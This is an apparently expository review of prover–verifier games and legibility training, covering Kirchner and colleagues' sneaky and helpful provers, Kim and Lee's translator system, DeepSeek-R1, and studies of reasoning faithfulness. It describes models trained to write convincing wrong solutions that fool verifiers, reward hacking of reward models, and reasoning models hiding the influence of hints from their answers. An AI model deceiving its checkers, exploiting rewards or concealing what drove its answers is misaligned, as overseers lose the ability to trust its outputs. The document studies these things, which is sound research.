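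Although the verifier moves first in every round, this only roughly matches the game in the theorem, because the verifier learns from how provers responded to earlier verifiers instead of anticipating the next response. Anticipating it exactly would require calculating how each change to the verifier alters the prover's best weights, which Hammond and Adam-Day call intractable for large provers. Saved solutions are a practical substitute, but a new prover may find a trick that no earlier prover used.

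### Three possible rewards

Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards for the prover:

- Signed relative convincingness compares each score with the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem, written in the same role. Let V′ be the score minus that average. If V′ is zero or less, the reward is −1. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ when the solution fits the role and −V′ when it doesn't.
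- Correctness-gated convincingness gives a solution its score V if it fits the role, and −2 otherwise.
- The third reward is the verifier's score alone. It has no roles and doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

In this invented batch, a prover writes four solutions to one problem. Their average score is 1.0.

| Solution | Answer | V | V′ | Signed relative, helpful | Signed relative, sneaky | Correctness-gated, helpful | Score alone |
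|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | Wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | Right | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Wrong | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Under signed relative convincingness, the helpful prover gets a positive reward only for A, while the sneaky prover would get one only for B if it had written the same batch.

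Solution C is correct, but the helpful prover gets less reward for it than for solution B, which is wrong. This breaks the theorem's condition that any solution that fits the prover's role must get more reward than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately chose to reward being convincing over fitting the role, and found that this improved legibility most.

It may also be one cause of the lost accuracy. A reward for correctness alone would treat A and C equally. Here, a correct solution with a below-average score earns −1 even if every solution in the batch is correct. On a problem the prover can't solve, a wrong solution that is slightly more convincing than average is penalized less than an unconvincing one. This gives the helpful prover a mild incentive to make its wrong answers look plausible.

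Correctness-gated convincingness follows the theory more closely, since C earns much more than B, but it led to worse training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that it makes the two provers adopt different styles. The helpful prover writes most of the right solutions and the sneaky prover most of the wrong ones, so a verifier can score well by recognising which prover wrote a solution instead of checking it. As evidence, they found that a very small model could tell the two provers apart throughout training with this reward, but not in the later rounds with signed relative convincingness.

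Rewarding only the verifier's score resembles the usual training of chatbots on human feedback, where a model is trained to maximise its score from a reward model. Kirchner and colleagues call this version iterative Goodharting, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. They ran each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, then used its solutions to train the next verifier.

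### What the sneaky prover adds

The sneaky prover produces errors that the current verifier misses, and the next verifier can learn to catch them. In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly finds that Shawna is 9, but then calculates 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round gives Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 75. The arithmetic in the later solution is right, so a verifier has to compare the calculation with the problem to catch the error.

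The sneaky prover also affects how the helpful prover writes. If a certain style makes errors hard to see, the sneaky prover can use it to get wrong answers accepted. The next verifier can then learn to score that style lower, so the helpful prover must write more clearly to score well. This works only while the two provers write too similarly for the verifier to simply learn to recognise the sneaky one.

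The sneaky prover needs some skill to be reliably wrong, because if it doesn't know the right answer, it might give it by accident. When Kim and Lee reproduced the original game with smaller models, they found training too slow, so they told the sneaky prover the right answer so that it could avoid it. This changed the difficulty of the sneaky role, and is one of several ways their reproduction differs from the original experiment.

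The method also deliberately trains a strong model to mislead a weaker one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that such training could produce models that are good at manipulating people. The concern extends to the helpful prover here, because the helpful and misleading provers share the same weights and differ only in their instructions.

### Why training needs an answer key

The main method needs an answer key at every stage. The key determines which solutions the verifier should score higher and whether the helpful or sneaky prover has done its job. Without it, the verifier's training data would have no labels, and nothing would distinguish a convincing wrong solution from a correct one. Even when the prover's reward depends only on the verifier's score, the developer needs the key to label the next verifier's data.

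People would want checkable solutions to many questions that have no answer key. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on varied problems with known answers and hoping that the legible style carries over to problems without them. They also suggest replacing some labels with signals such as whether repeated attempts agree. They didn't test either idea, and repeated attempts can all make the same mistake.

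Shao and colleagues try to reduce this dependence for mathematical proofs. Their verifier looks for flaws without a reference solution. When a new proof is hard to judge, they use more computing power to check it, then use the result as a label to train a better verifier. They use that verifier to train a better prover. This can extend training to problems without an answer key, but errors in the automatic labels can carry over to the next verifier.

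*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that machine learning researchers have mainly used prover–verifier games for training. A learned verifier could also check solutions after the prover is deployed, but its reliability would depend on how closely the errors in those solutions resemble the ones it was trained on.

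## What the weak-verifier experiment lost and gained

The theorem behind the prover–verifier game rules out a loss of accuracy only for a prover that can solve every problem. To see what happens with a real model, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics in two ways, once for correct answers alone and once in the game. People then judged solutions from both versions, with 45 seconds per solution.

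### Right answers that people could not follow

The correctness-only solver's accuracy rose well above the starting model's, but its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways within one solution. Later in training the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length. It is sensible to solve a problem several ways to be right more often, and the reward did not penalize solutions that took longer to read.

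The contractors judged solutions from the starting model and from the correctness-only solver after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. They could reliably tell right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but were slower and less accurate with the trained solver's. OpenAI reports that they made nearly twice as many errors when judging highly optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the solver often got wrong, which is where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

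The study included 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgements. Each person saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each solver, worked for at most four hours, and had no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance.

The experiment's measure of legibility mixes clarity with length, though. Someone who can't finish reading a solution in 45 seconds has to guess, so a long solution scores badly even if every line is clear. A reader with ten minutes might have found the 3,000-step solutions tedious but understandable.

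The choice of problems may also have exaggerated the decline. Kirchner and colleagues sampled 128 solutions to each problem and excluded problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round. An accurate solver gets many easy problems right every time, so the problems left for the contractors are harder. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because the decline was still visible after the researchers grouped the problems by how often the solver got them right.

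### Half the gain, with readable solutions

In the main run of the game, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, its solutions stayed coherent, and the contractors judged them faster and more accurately. By the end, the contractors judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's, so the game raised accuracy without a lasting loss of legibility, but also without a gain in legibility over the starting model.

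Kirchner and colleagues show the final accuracies only in plots. Kim and Lee give them as 60% for the checkable solver and 80% for the correctness-only solver. The legibility tax is therefore about 20 percentage points, though with figures this round it could easily be a few points more or less. OpenAI's statement that the game achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness-only training fits these figures if the starting model scored about 40%.

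| Solver | Accuracy | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | About 40% (implied) | Reliably |
| Trained for right answers alone | About 80% | More slowly, with nearly twice the errors |
| Trained in the game | About 60% | About as well as the starting model's |

It is less clear that a hurried reader is better off with the checkable solver. Suppose people misjudge a share e of the checkable solver's solutions, whether right or wrong, and twice that share of the correctness-only solver's. On 1,000 problems, they would accept:

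| Out of 1,000 problems | Correctness-only solver | Checkable solver |
|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 800 × (1 − 2e) | 600 × (1 − e) |
| Wrong and accepted | 200 × 2e = 400e | 400 × e = 400e |

The reader accepts the same number of wrong answers from both solvers, because the correctness-only solver makes half as many mistakes but people miss twice the share of them. The correctness-only solver also gives the reader more accepted right answers as long as e, the share of the checkable solver's solutions that people misjudge, is below 20%. When e is 10%, for example, the reader gets 640 from the correctness-only solver and 540 from the checkable one. The checkable solver is better only when e is between 20% and 25%, the point at which people would be guessing about the correctness-only solver's work.

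This calculation is rough. People may miss wrong solutions more often than they reject right ones, especially on hard problems, which would favour the checkable solver. Even so, a 20-point loss of accuracy is a lot to offset when the solver makes mistakes without trying to mislead. The case for the game is stronger if a solver might write wrong solutions that are meant to convince.

### How hard the verifier became to fool

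In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. That could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, so Kirchner and colleagues trained separate models solely to fool the verifier, using each of the game's three rewards. With the two rewards that assign roles, an attack counted as successful once 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. When the attacker was rewarded only for its score, the attack counted as successful once its accuracy fell below 20%.

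The attackers generally needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds. Larger verifiers resisted attacks better. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack worked until round 4.

Surviving 8,000 steps doesn't prove that the verifier is sound. The researchers trained all the attackers with the same kind of reinforcement learning as the provers in the game, and didn't try the standard techniques for attacking language models, such as using the verifier's own weights to search for inputs that fool it. They describe their tests as far from complete. The results show that the verifier became harder to deceive, which is useful but much weaker than the theorem's soundness condition.

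In another test, the verifier picked the highest-scoring solution from a set in which half were right and half were wrong. Larger sets are more likely to include a wrong solution with a high score. Verifiers from later rounds chose better, but each chose among solutions by the prover from its own round, so clearer writing by the provers could also explain the improvement.

### What people made of the deceptive solutions

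The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but its later ones tended to be sound except in one place. When GPT-4 rated small portions of each solution, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low.

A solution from round 3 shows the pattern. Two flatmates need to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The solution's only error is dividing 1,150 by 400 and getting 3.25 instead of 2.875. As a result, the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

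People caught a comparatively large share of the deceptive solutions, but that share fell over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed, in which ten contractors had at most one minute per solution. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their growing practice would have hidden some of any real decline, but they may also have become more tired, which could have lowered the share even if the solutions were no harder to judge.

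The main study avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random, but it didn't include the sneaky prover's work, so it supports only the claim that people can judge the helpful prover's ordinary mistakes. The weak evidence on deception suggests that the game made wrong solutions harder for people to spot. This would not be surprising, since each new verifier learned from the sneaky prover's earlier tricks, while the contractors never found out whether their judgements were right.

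### The other rewards

Training went badly with correctness-gated convincingness, the reward that ranks any right solution by the helpful prover above any wrong one, although this reward might be expected to reduce accuracy less. The sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number started to rise again only from round 5. The researchers didn't test these solutions on people.

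The comparison may not be fair, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data for the reward they ended up preferring, then reused it for this one. A better mix might have preserved more accuracy, but nobody tested this.

Rewarding provers only for the verifier's score gave mixed results. Over the rounds, provers generally took longer to exploit the verifier, although verifiers of one size got somewhat worse. The verifiers didn't always get better at resisting the role-based attacks. In the pilot study, people judged the solutions no better in later rounds than in earlier ones. A verifier can become harder to exploit without the prover's writing becoming any clearer to people, though the pilot's flaws apply to this finding too.

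### Verifiers that were too small or too large

Training went similarly for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute, but failed outside that range.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. One prover was asked for the age of Shawna's father. It wrote a long passage about defining useful concepts and notations, repeating the same phrases, and then answered "385 dollars". The correct answer was 45. A verifier this small may be unable to check the mathematics, in which case the prover can only learn which phrases the verifier scores highly.

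A verifier as large as the prover led to high accuracy but poor legibility, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself. A verifier that can solve the problem on its own also relies less on a clear explanation, so it may put little pressure on the prover to write one.

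The researchers can't rule out that poor settings caused both failures, since they had tuned the data mix only for the verifier with a thousandth of the compute. If the settings didn't cause them, a developer has to find a verifier weak enough to need an explanation but strong enough to follow it. The right size would presumably depend on how hard the problems are.

### Where the twenty points went

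Most of the 20-point loss was probably due to how the training went, rather than to a large gap between the most accurate checkable solver possible and the most accurate solver of any kind. Grade-school problems have short solutions made of a few arithmetic steps, and if a small verifier can follow those steps, a solver that is both accurate and checkable should exist. An accuracy of 80% was also not close to the limit, since *TinyGSM* (Liu et al., 2023) had already reported more than 80% on these problems with small language models.

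Kirchner and colleagues note that the prover's solution was also its chain of thought, so the same text had to help it find the answer and convince the verifier. Trying three approaches and abandoning two may help a solver get the right answer, but it makes the explanation confusing. The researchers say their estimate of the trade-off may therefore be too pessimistic. Kim and Lee likewise suggest that the lack of separate reasoning before the written proof could be a main cause of the trade-off. The 2024 experiment can't test this, because none of its provers could reason separately from the solution they wrote.

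Using the same weights for the helpful and sneaky roles may also have lowered accuracy. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, and Kirchner and colleagues think learning the sneaky role may have interfered with the helpful one. Only about half of the prover's attempts were in the helpful role, so a correctness-only solver trained for the same number of attempts would have had about twice as much practice at finding correct answers.

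The run with the equal-sized verifier is evidence that shared weights don't explain all of the lost accuracy. The helpful and sneaky roles shared weights there too, but the prover still became highly accurate. The verifier's own judgement must therefore matter as well. In the runs that rewarded only the verifier's score, larger verifiers also led to higher peak accuracy. A weak verifier gives low scores to some right solutions and high scores to some wrong ones, and the preferred reward penalised the helpful prover for right solutions with below-average scores. Isolating the effect of shared weights would require training the helpful prover as a separate model against the same series of verifiers, which the researchers did only for the sneaky role.

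The measured loss also depends on when training stopped. The human study used the helpful prover from the end of each round, when its accuracy had often started to fall. Using the prover from when it was most accurate might have reduced the loss, although its solutions might have been less clear.

Stopping the correctness-only solver early might have achieved the same accuracy and legibility as the game, without a verifier or a sneaky prover. That solver also passed through 60% accuracy on its way from 40% to 80%, and its solutions may still have been readable at that point. The study doesn't compare the two solvers at equal accuracy, so this remains possible. However, early stopping would not have produced a verifier trained to resist deception.

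Finally, the researchers did little tuning. They used the default ChatGPT settings for the learning rate, the optimiser and the penalty for drifting from the starting weights, and they chose the data mix to make the verifier robust rather than the prover accurate. Settings developed for ordinary training may suit the correctness-only solver better than a single model trained in two competing roles.

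The data don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the 20 points, but they suggest that shared weights aren't the whole explanation and that the verifier's ability matters. Measuring the effect of using one text both to find the answer and to explain it clearly would require a different experiment, in which the solver finds its answer before being asked to explain it.

### Other tasks and newer models

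This 2024 result comes from one easy dataset, whose solutions follow a fairly standard pattern. ChatGPT wrote many of the problems, so some answers in the key may be wrong, although verifier accuracy did not differ significantly between real and synthetic problems in preliminary checks. Before the game, the models had been lightly trained on mathematical text that included some of the dataset's training problems, but training followed a similar course when Kirchner and colleagues started from a model without that preparation.

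Kim and Lee reran the experiment with small open models and found some support for the direction of the result, though their prover reached only 22.3%. They used the same kind of easy problems and changed several parts of the method, so their rerun is weak evidence of how large the loss would be elsewhere. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* was still citing the original experiment for the finding about human readers in September 2026.

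Hammond and Adam-Day applied the idea to computer code. Their verifier, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether a Python program met its specification, and the stronger GPT-4o served as the prover. The programs were human solutions to coding challenges. GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best methods made the verifier about 11% more accurate than one trained alone.

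Some of that advantage may come from comparing against a weak baseline. The verifier trained alone had learned to reject too many programs because its training data included only the cases it had judged correctly. When the researchers replaced some of its verdicts with the right ones during training, it became much more accurate. The prover also didn't write the programs, so the experiment can't show whether requiring checkable code makes a solver worse at programming.

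*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) takes a related approach to tasks without an answer key. It uses reinforcement learning to find responses that a reward model wrongly scores highly, then trains the reward model on them. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit, and other models trained with them performed better. Training a verifier on deceptive examples can therefore help the solver, but this work didn't require solutions that a weaker reader could check.

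Roytburg and colleagues provide newer evidence on whether solvers trained for correct answers still become hard to check. They tested how well weak models could spot wrong reasoning by open reasoning models on competition mathematics. They scored the weak models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. In one test they planted the errors, and in the other they used the reasoning models' own mistakes on problems that most of those models failed.

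| Model that wrote the reasoning | F1 on planted errors | F1 on its own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

GPT-OSS-120B fits the 2024 pattern, since it was the most accurate model in the study and its errors were much harder to detect. DeepSeek-R1 fits less well, because its developers relied heavily on rewards for right answers, yet weak models could check its reasoning fairly well. That reasoning typically runs to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a person with 45 seconds would probably have done much worse at checking it. As with the earlier correlation, differences between unrelated models can't be traced to their rewards alone.

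Asking for usable reasoning doesn't always measurably reduce accuracy, as the tandem training by Jiao and colleagues showed. Roytburg and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues (2026) in which training a model to write reasoning that others can continue improved its abilities. Neither method makes the harder demand of the 2024 game, which trains the solver against a verifier that somebody is trying to fool.

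On graduate-level science questions, weak models were no better at detecting errors in reasoning that was more useful to them, once the researchers controlled for length. Roytburg and colleagues think the weak models lacked the necessary facts. A reader can check a multiplication from the page alone, but may need outside knowledge to check a claim about a chemical reaction, however clearly it is written.

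## Solving first and rewriting the solution afterwards

In the 2024 game, the prover had to use a single text both to reach an answer and to persuade a small verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested splitting the work between two models, one trained for accuracy and free to reason in any way, and the other trained to turn that reasoning into a well-written proof. They also wanted to avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought, since this might teach a model to hide its intentions.

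The idea matches how people do mathematics. Someone might try small cases, guess a pattern and then write a proof that mentions neither. They would solve fewer problems if they weren't allowed to guess, but the finished proof doesn't need to include the guesses. Rewriting doesn't help, though, if the solver gets the right answer from patterns in its training data and no short argument supports it. The second model then can't write a solution that a careful verifier should accept, so the verifier rejects some right answers even though the solver is just as accurate as before.

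### A frozen solver and two translators

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, takes the problem and the solver's solution and rewrites the solution for the verifier. As in the original game, this model plays two roles. The faithful translator should produce a convincing argument for the solver's answer, whether or not it is right. The sneaky translator should produce a convincing argument for a wrong answer, and is given the true answer so that it can avoid arguing for that one.

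Let s(x) be the solver's solution to problem x, and τ(s(x)) the faithful translator's version. As before, c is 1 if a text's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and v is the verifier's score. The system should meet three conditions:

- Faithfulness: for every problem x, τ(s(x)) ends with the same answer as s(x).
- Completeness: for every problem x, if c(x, τ(s(x))) = 1, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1.
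- Soundness: for every problem x and every text z, if c(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0.

The "if" in the completeness condition was not in the 2024 version. Because of it, a wrong answer no longer violates completeness, and the verifier only has to reject it.

According to the theorem, the three conditions hold exactly when the verifier and the translators are at a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. Suppose first that the conditions hold. When the solver is right, the faithful translator gets the top score and can't improve. When the solver is wrong, soundness guarantees it a score of 0, but switching to the right answer would earn even less, because the reward ranks playing the assigned role above being convincing. The sneaky translator also scores 0 whatever it writes. The verifier makes no mistakes, so no player gains by changing strategy.

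The other direction largely follows the 2024 proof. At an equilibrium the verifier's loss must be zero, which leads to completeness and soundness. Faithfulness holds because an unfaithful translator could get a higher reward by keeping the solver's answer.

In the 2024 theorem, the prover at equilibrium solves every problem, whereas here the system is exactly as accurate as its solver. If the solver is right 57% of the time, the verifier would accept the correct 57% of solutions and reject the rest, so there would be no legibility tax and no accepted errors. But the proof rests on the same idealised assumptions as the 2024 one. It also doesn't guarantee clear writing, because a verifier that could solve every problem itself would satisfy all three conditions by looking only at the final answers.

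### A reward with a sign flip

For each solver solution, the translator writes four versions in the same role. Kim and Lee take the verifier's score for each version on an unbounded scale, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation to get v′. A version earns −2 if it doesn't fit its role or if its v′ is zero or less. Otherwise, the sneaky translator earns v′, and the faithful translator earns v′ if the solver was right and −v′ if it was wrong.

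This sign flip is apparently meant to stop the faithful translator from making wrong answers look good. A faithful rewrite of a wrong solution should expose the error and therefore be unconvincing. The theorem's version of the reward has no sign flip, so the faithful translator always gains from a higher score, and both translators are rewarded for fooling the verifier when the solver is wrong.

However, under the reward as the paper states it, the flip doesn't make an unconvincing rewrite the best choice. In this invented group, all four versions keep the solver's answer.

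| Version | Verifier's score | v′ | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.37 | 1.37 | −1.37 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.34 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.37 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver was wrong, B gets the highest reward because it is only slightly more convincing than average, and C and D get the lowest because the verifier found them least convincing. With any four versions, v′ can't exceed about 1.73, so even the most convincing rewrite of a wrong answer always earns more than −2. Training compares each reward with the average of the other three, so it would make B much more likely, A very slightly more likely, and C and D less likely. The flip removes most of the incentive to be extremely convincing about a wrong answer, but it still favours being somewhat convincing.

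The translator also isn't given any information about whether the solver was right, which affects only the reward. To benefit from the flip, the translator would have to spot the solver's mistakes itself and write less persuasively about them, which is hard for a model that started with the same weights as the solver.

### The test on grade-school problems

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B, an open chat model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, for the solver and the translators, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They trained the models over eight rounds on 16,000 grade-school problems, half for the verifier and half for the other models. The verifier learned from the translations from every round so far, with each round counting twice as much as the one before. They measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

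| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for right answers | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers in the whole test. The difference in accuracy is one problem. By the formula used so far, the legibility tax is 0.1 points for the translated solutions, compared with 34.7 points for the ordinary game.

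The method's design almost guarantees that the first of these figures is close to zero. The solver is frozen, so training the translator can't make it worse. The translator also receives the solver's final answer, with instructions to end with it. A program that deleted the solver's reasoning and printed only its answer would have scored 57.0% too. The test therefore shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can be trained to do a necessary but easier part of the method, which is copying an answer reliably while rewriting the text around it.

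The 22.3% is weak evidence of how much accuracy the ordinary game loses compared with answer-only training. The game achieved about half the accuracy gain of answer-only training in the 2024 experiment, but about a quarter in Kim and Lee's. They stopped the game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up, and the helpful prover's accuracy tended to fall during training. As in the 2024 experiment, their prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the loss.

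The translator system therefore differs from the ordinary game in two ways. It uses separate texts for solving and explaining, and the verifier's judgement never affects its solver. Testing a single model that reasons in private and then writes a proof, with the verifier seeing only the proof, would help separate these effects. If this model matched the trained solver's 57%, a separate text would be enough to reach that accuracy. If it fell well short, much of the translator system's advantage would come from freezing the solver. Kim and Lee suggest adding reasoning to the ordinary game as future work.

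Rewriting also takes computing power every time somebody uses the system. If the translation is about as long as the original solution, it takes roughly as much computing power as a second attempt at the problem. By Leike's measure, this is a performance tax of about 100%, even though the accuracy is unchanged. A fairer comparison would be between the translator system and a solver that may use the same computing power to try twice.

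### Right answers that the verifier rejects

Somebody who relies on the verifier needs to know how often a solution is both accepted and right, but Kim and Lee don't report how often their verifier accepted anything. They plot its average scores for the first two rounds, and the sneaky translator took longer to become convincing in the second. That suggests the verifier had become more robust, but the scores don't show how many right answers it accepted.

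If the verifier accepts a share a of the correct translations, the translator system's accepted-and-right rate in this test is 56.9% × a. The ordinary game's rate can't exceed 22.3%, even if its verifier accepts every right solution. The translator system therefore does better as long as its verifier accepts more than 39% of the correct translations.

The margin would be smaller against a stronger version of the game. The 2024 accuracies were 80% for the correctness-only solver and 60% for the checkable one. If the verifier accepted 95% of the checkable solver's right answers, 57% of problems would end with a correct, accepted solution. A translator added to the 80% solver would need to get about 71% of that solver's right answers accepted to match this rate. It might well manage this on grade-school problems, but it may not on problems where the solver's route is long or partly intuitive.

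Translation could also make wrong answers harder to catch. Hesitation and contradictions in a solver's output warn the reader that its answer may be wrong, and a translator removes that warning when it writes a clean argument for the same answer. Acceptance rates for wrong translations therefore matter as much as those for right ones, especially since the sign flip does little to discourage polished errors.

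Kim and Lee did not have people judge the translations, but they print samples and observe that the faithful translator's output generally became shorter and more structured. In one sample, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver correctly calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The translator's first version is wordy but includes both steps. Its version from round 8 is much shorter, but it calculates 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

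This makes the solution harder for a reader to check. The sneaky translator's round-8 solution has the same two steps but gives the wrong answer, 126. The written reasoning in the two solutions is therefore nearly identical, and it supports the wrong answer better than the right one. A reader has to work out the last step unaided to tell which solution is correct. This is only one sample, but it shows how a translation can satisfy the reward without being easier to check.

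The choice of verifier may have contributed. Qwen2-1.5B is smaller than Llama-2-7B but about a year newer, so it may not have been weaker at this kind of mathematics. If the verifier can add 42 and 126 itself, the translator doesn't need to write the sum down. In a preliminary trial, an even smaller verifier, with half a billion parameters, brought little visible improvement in legibility.

### Models that think before they answer

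Reasoning models, which became common after the 2024 experiment, already write a long chain of thought first and then a separate answer for the user. One of the training examples in *DeepSeek-R1* shows the difference. The problem comes down to finding a whole number n for which n⁴ + 289 is a perfect square. The chain of thought starts with a geometric picture, switches to calculus, expresses doubt about the result, rechecks it and finally tests n = 12. The written answer keeps the geometric picture, the calculus and a short factorisation that leads to 12, but leaves out the doubts and the rechecking. A reader can check that 12 works in one line, because 12⁴ + 289 = 21,025 = 145².

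In this arrangement, a developer can reward clarity in the answer without grading the reasoning. DeepSeek did something similar in the last stage of training its R1 model. A reward model scored only the final text for helpfulness, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The table compares the finished model with the version just before that stage, and with R1-Zero, an earlier model that DeepSeek trained without asking for readable reasoning.

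| Test | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

During the last stage, an AI judge that saw only the final text came to prefer the model's answers much more often, and the model's accuracy didn't fall. This is encouraging, but the same stage also included more training on problems with checkable answers, which could have hidden a loss of accuracy. The reward model had learned to predict which of two answers another AI system preferred, on questions that didn't call for reasoning, and people can't necessarily check an answer just because they like it.

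R1-Zero scores higher than the finished model on CNMO and GPQA, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to making solutions readable. The finished model is also far better at programming.

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports that when the company trained for longer on the helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek blames flaws in the reward model, which the solver had learned to exploit, and it limited preference rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Scoring only the final text evidently didn't protect the model's ability to solve problems. The same weights produce the thinking and the answer, so a reward for one can change the other. Kim and Lee avoid this by freezing the solver, but this requires running a second model.

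### Whether the answer follows from the thinking

Rewarding the written answer would put accuracy at less risk if the model had solved the whole problem before writing it. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether this happens in six open models. They changed the conclusion of finished thinking by adding either a bare statement that another option was correct or a plausible argument for another option. The model then had to answer immediately in one condition and could write an explanation first in the other.

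If the explanation only summarised the thinking, a model would give the same answer whether it answered straight after thinking or explained first. On graduate-level science questions, the two answers differed about 30% of the time in four of the models, 16% in the most stable and 51% in the smallest. On easier factual questions, they differed 5% to 22% of the time. In one case, the thinking ended by choosing option B for a question about Tunisia. The model answered B when it had to answer at once, but argued its way to A when it could explain.

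These rates come from thinking that had been tampered with, so they probably overstate how often a model departs from its conclusion in normal use. Xiong and colleagues also point out that ignoring a false conclusion may improve accuracy. Still, the experiment shows that these models can keep reasoning while they write the answer. Training them to write that text more clearly could therefore change which answer they give. This could reduce accuracy somewhat, or improve it if explaining the solution helps the model notice a mistake.

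More training on right answers may weaken the connection further. One model in the study was made by giving another model extra training of this kind. It followed the altered conclusion on 30% of the science questions, compared with 41% for the original model.

Written answers also leave out influences that the model acknowledges in its thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer. In 0.5%, it acknowledged the hint only in its answer, and in 11.8% it did not acknowledge it at all. The answer therefore contained no acknowledgment of the hint in about two-thirds of the cases.

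Asking a model what influenced its answer doesn't reliably reveal the influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' reasoning, which reliably changed their outputs, but the models rarely mentioned the inserted text when asked afterwards. They almost never disclosed the most blatant insertions. Even Qwen3-235B, which disclosed milder insertions comparatively often, disclosed the most blatant ones only 17.9% of the time.

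If every step of a mathematical proof is valid, the conclusion holds, even if the solver got the idea from a hint. How the solver reached the answer matters more when the verifier has to take part of the solution on trust, as it may with scientific facts. The verifier would then have good reason to doubt an answer if it knew the solver had merely followed a hint, but a well-written translation of the solution would conceal this.

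A reader could also look at the model's thinking, but it is often long and not always available. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash out of their study because their developers release only summaries of the thinking. Users of such models see a rewritten answer and a summary of the thinking, and can't compare either with the original.

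## Rating each step of the reasoning: the claim of a negative tax

Kim and Lee protected their solver's accuracy by keeping the verifier's judgement away from it. Process supervision, by contrast, judges every step of the solver's reasoning. OpenAI reported that it had a negative alignment tax in mathematics, meaning that it raised accuracy. But in the experiment behind that claim, OpenAI trained a model to choose among finished solutions and never changed the solver that wrote them.

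### From step labels to a chosen solution

A process reward model gives a score to each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues built and tested theirs in four stages:

1. A solver made from GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, with each step on a new line.
2. People labelled the steps in order, usually stopping at the first negative one. They knew the right final answer but had no worked solution to compare with.
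3. A second model made from GPT-4 learned to predict the label at the end of each step.
4. For each test problem, the solver wrote 1,860 solutions, the reward model scored them, and the system returned the solution with the highest score.

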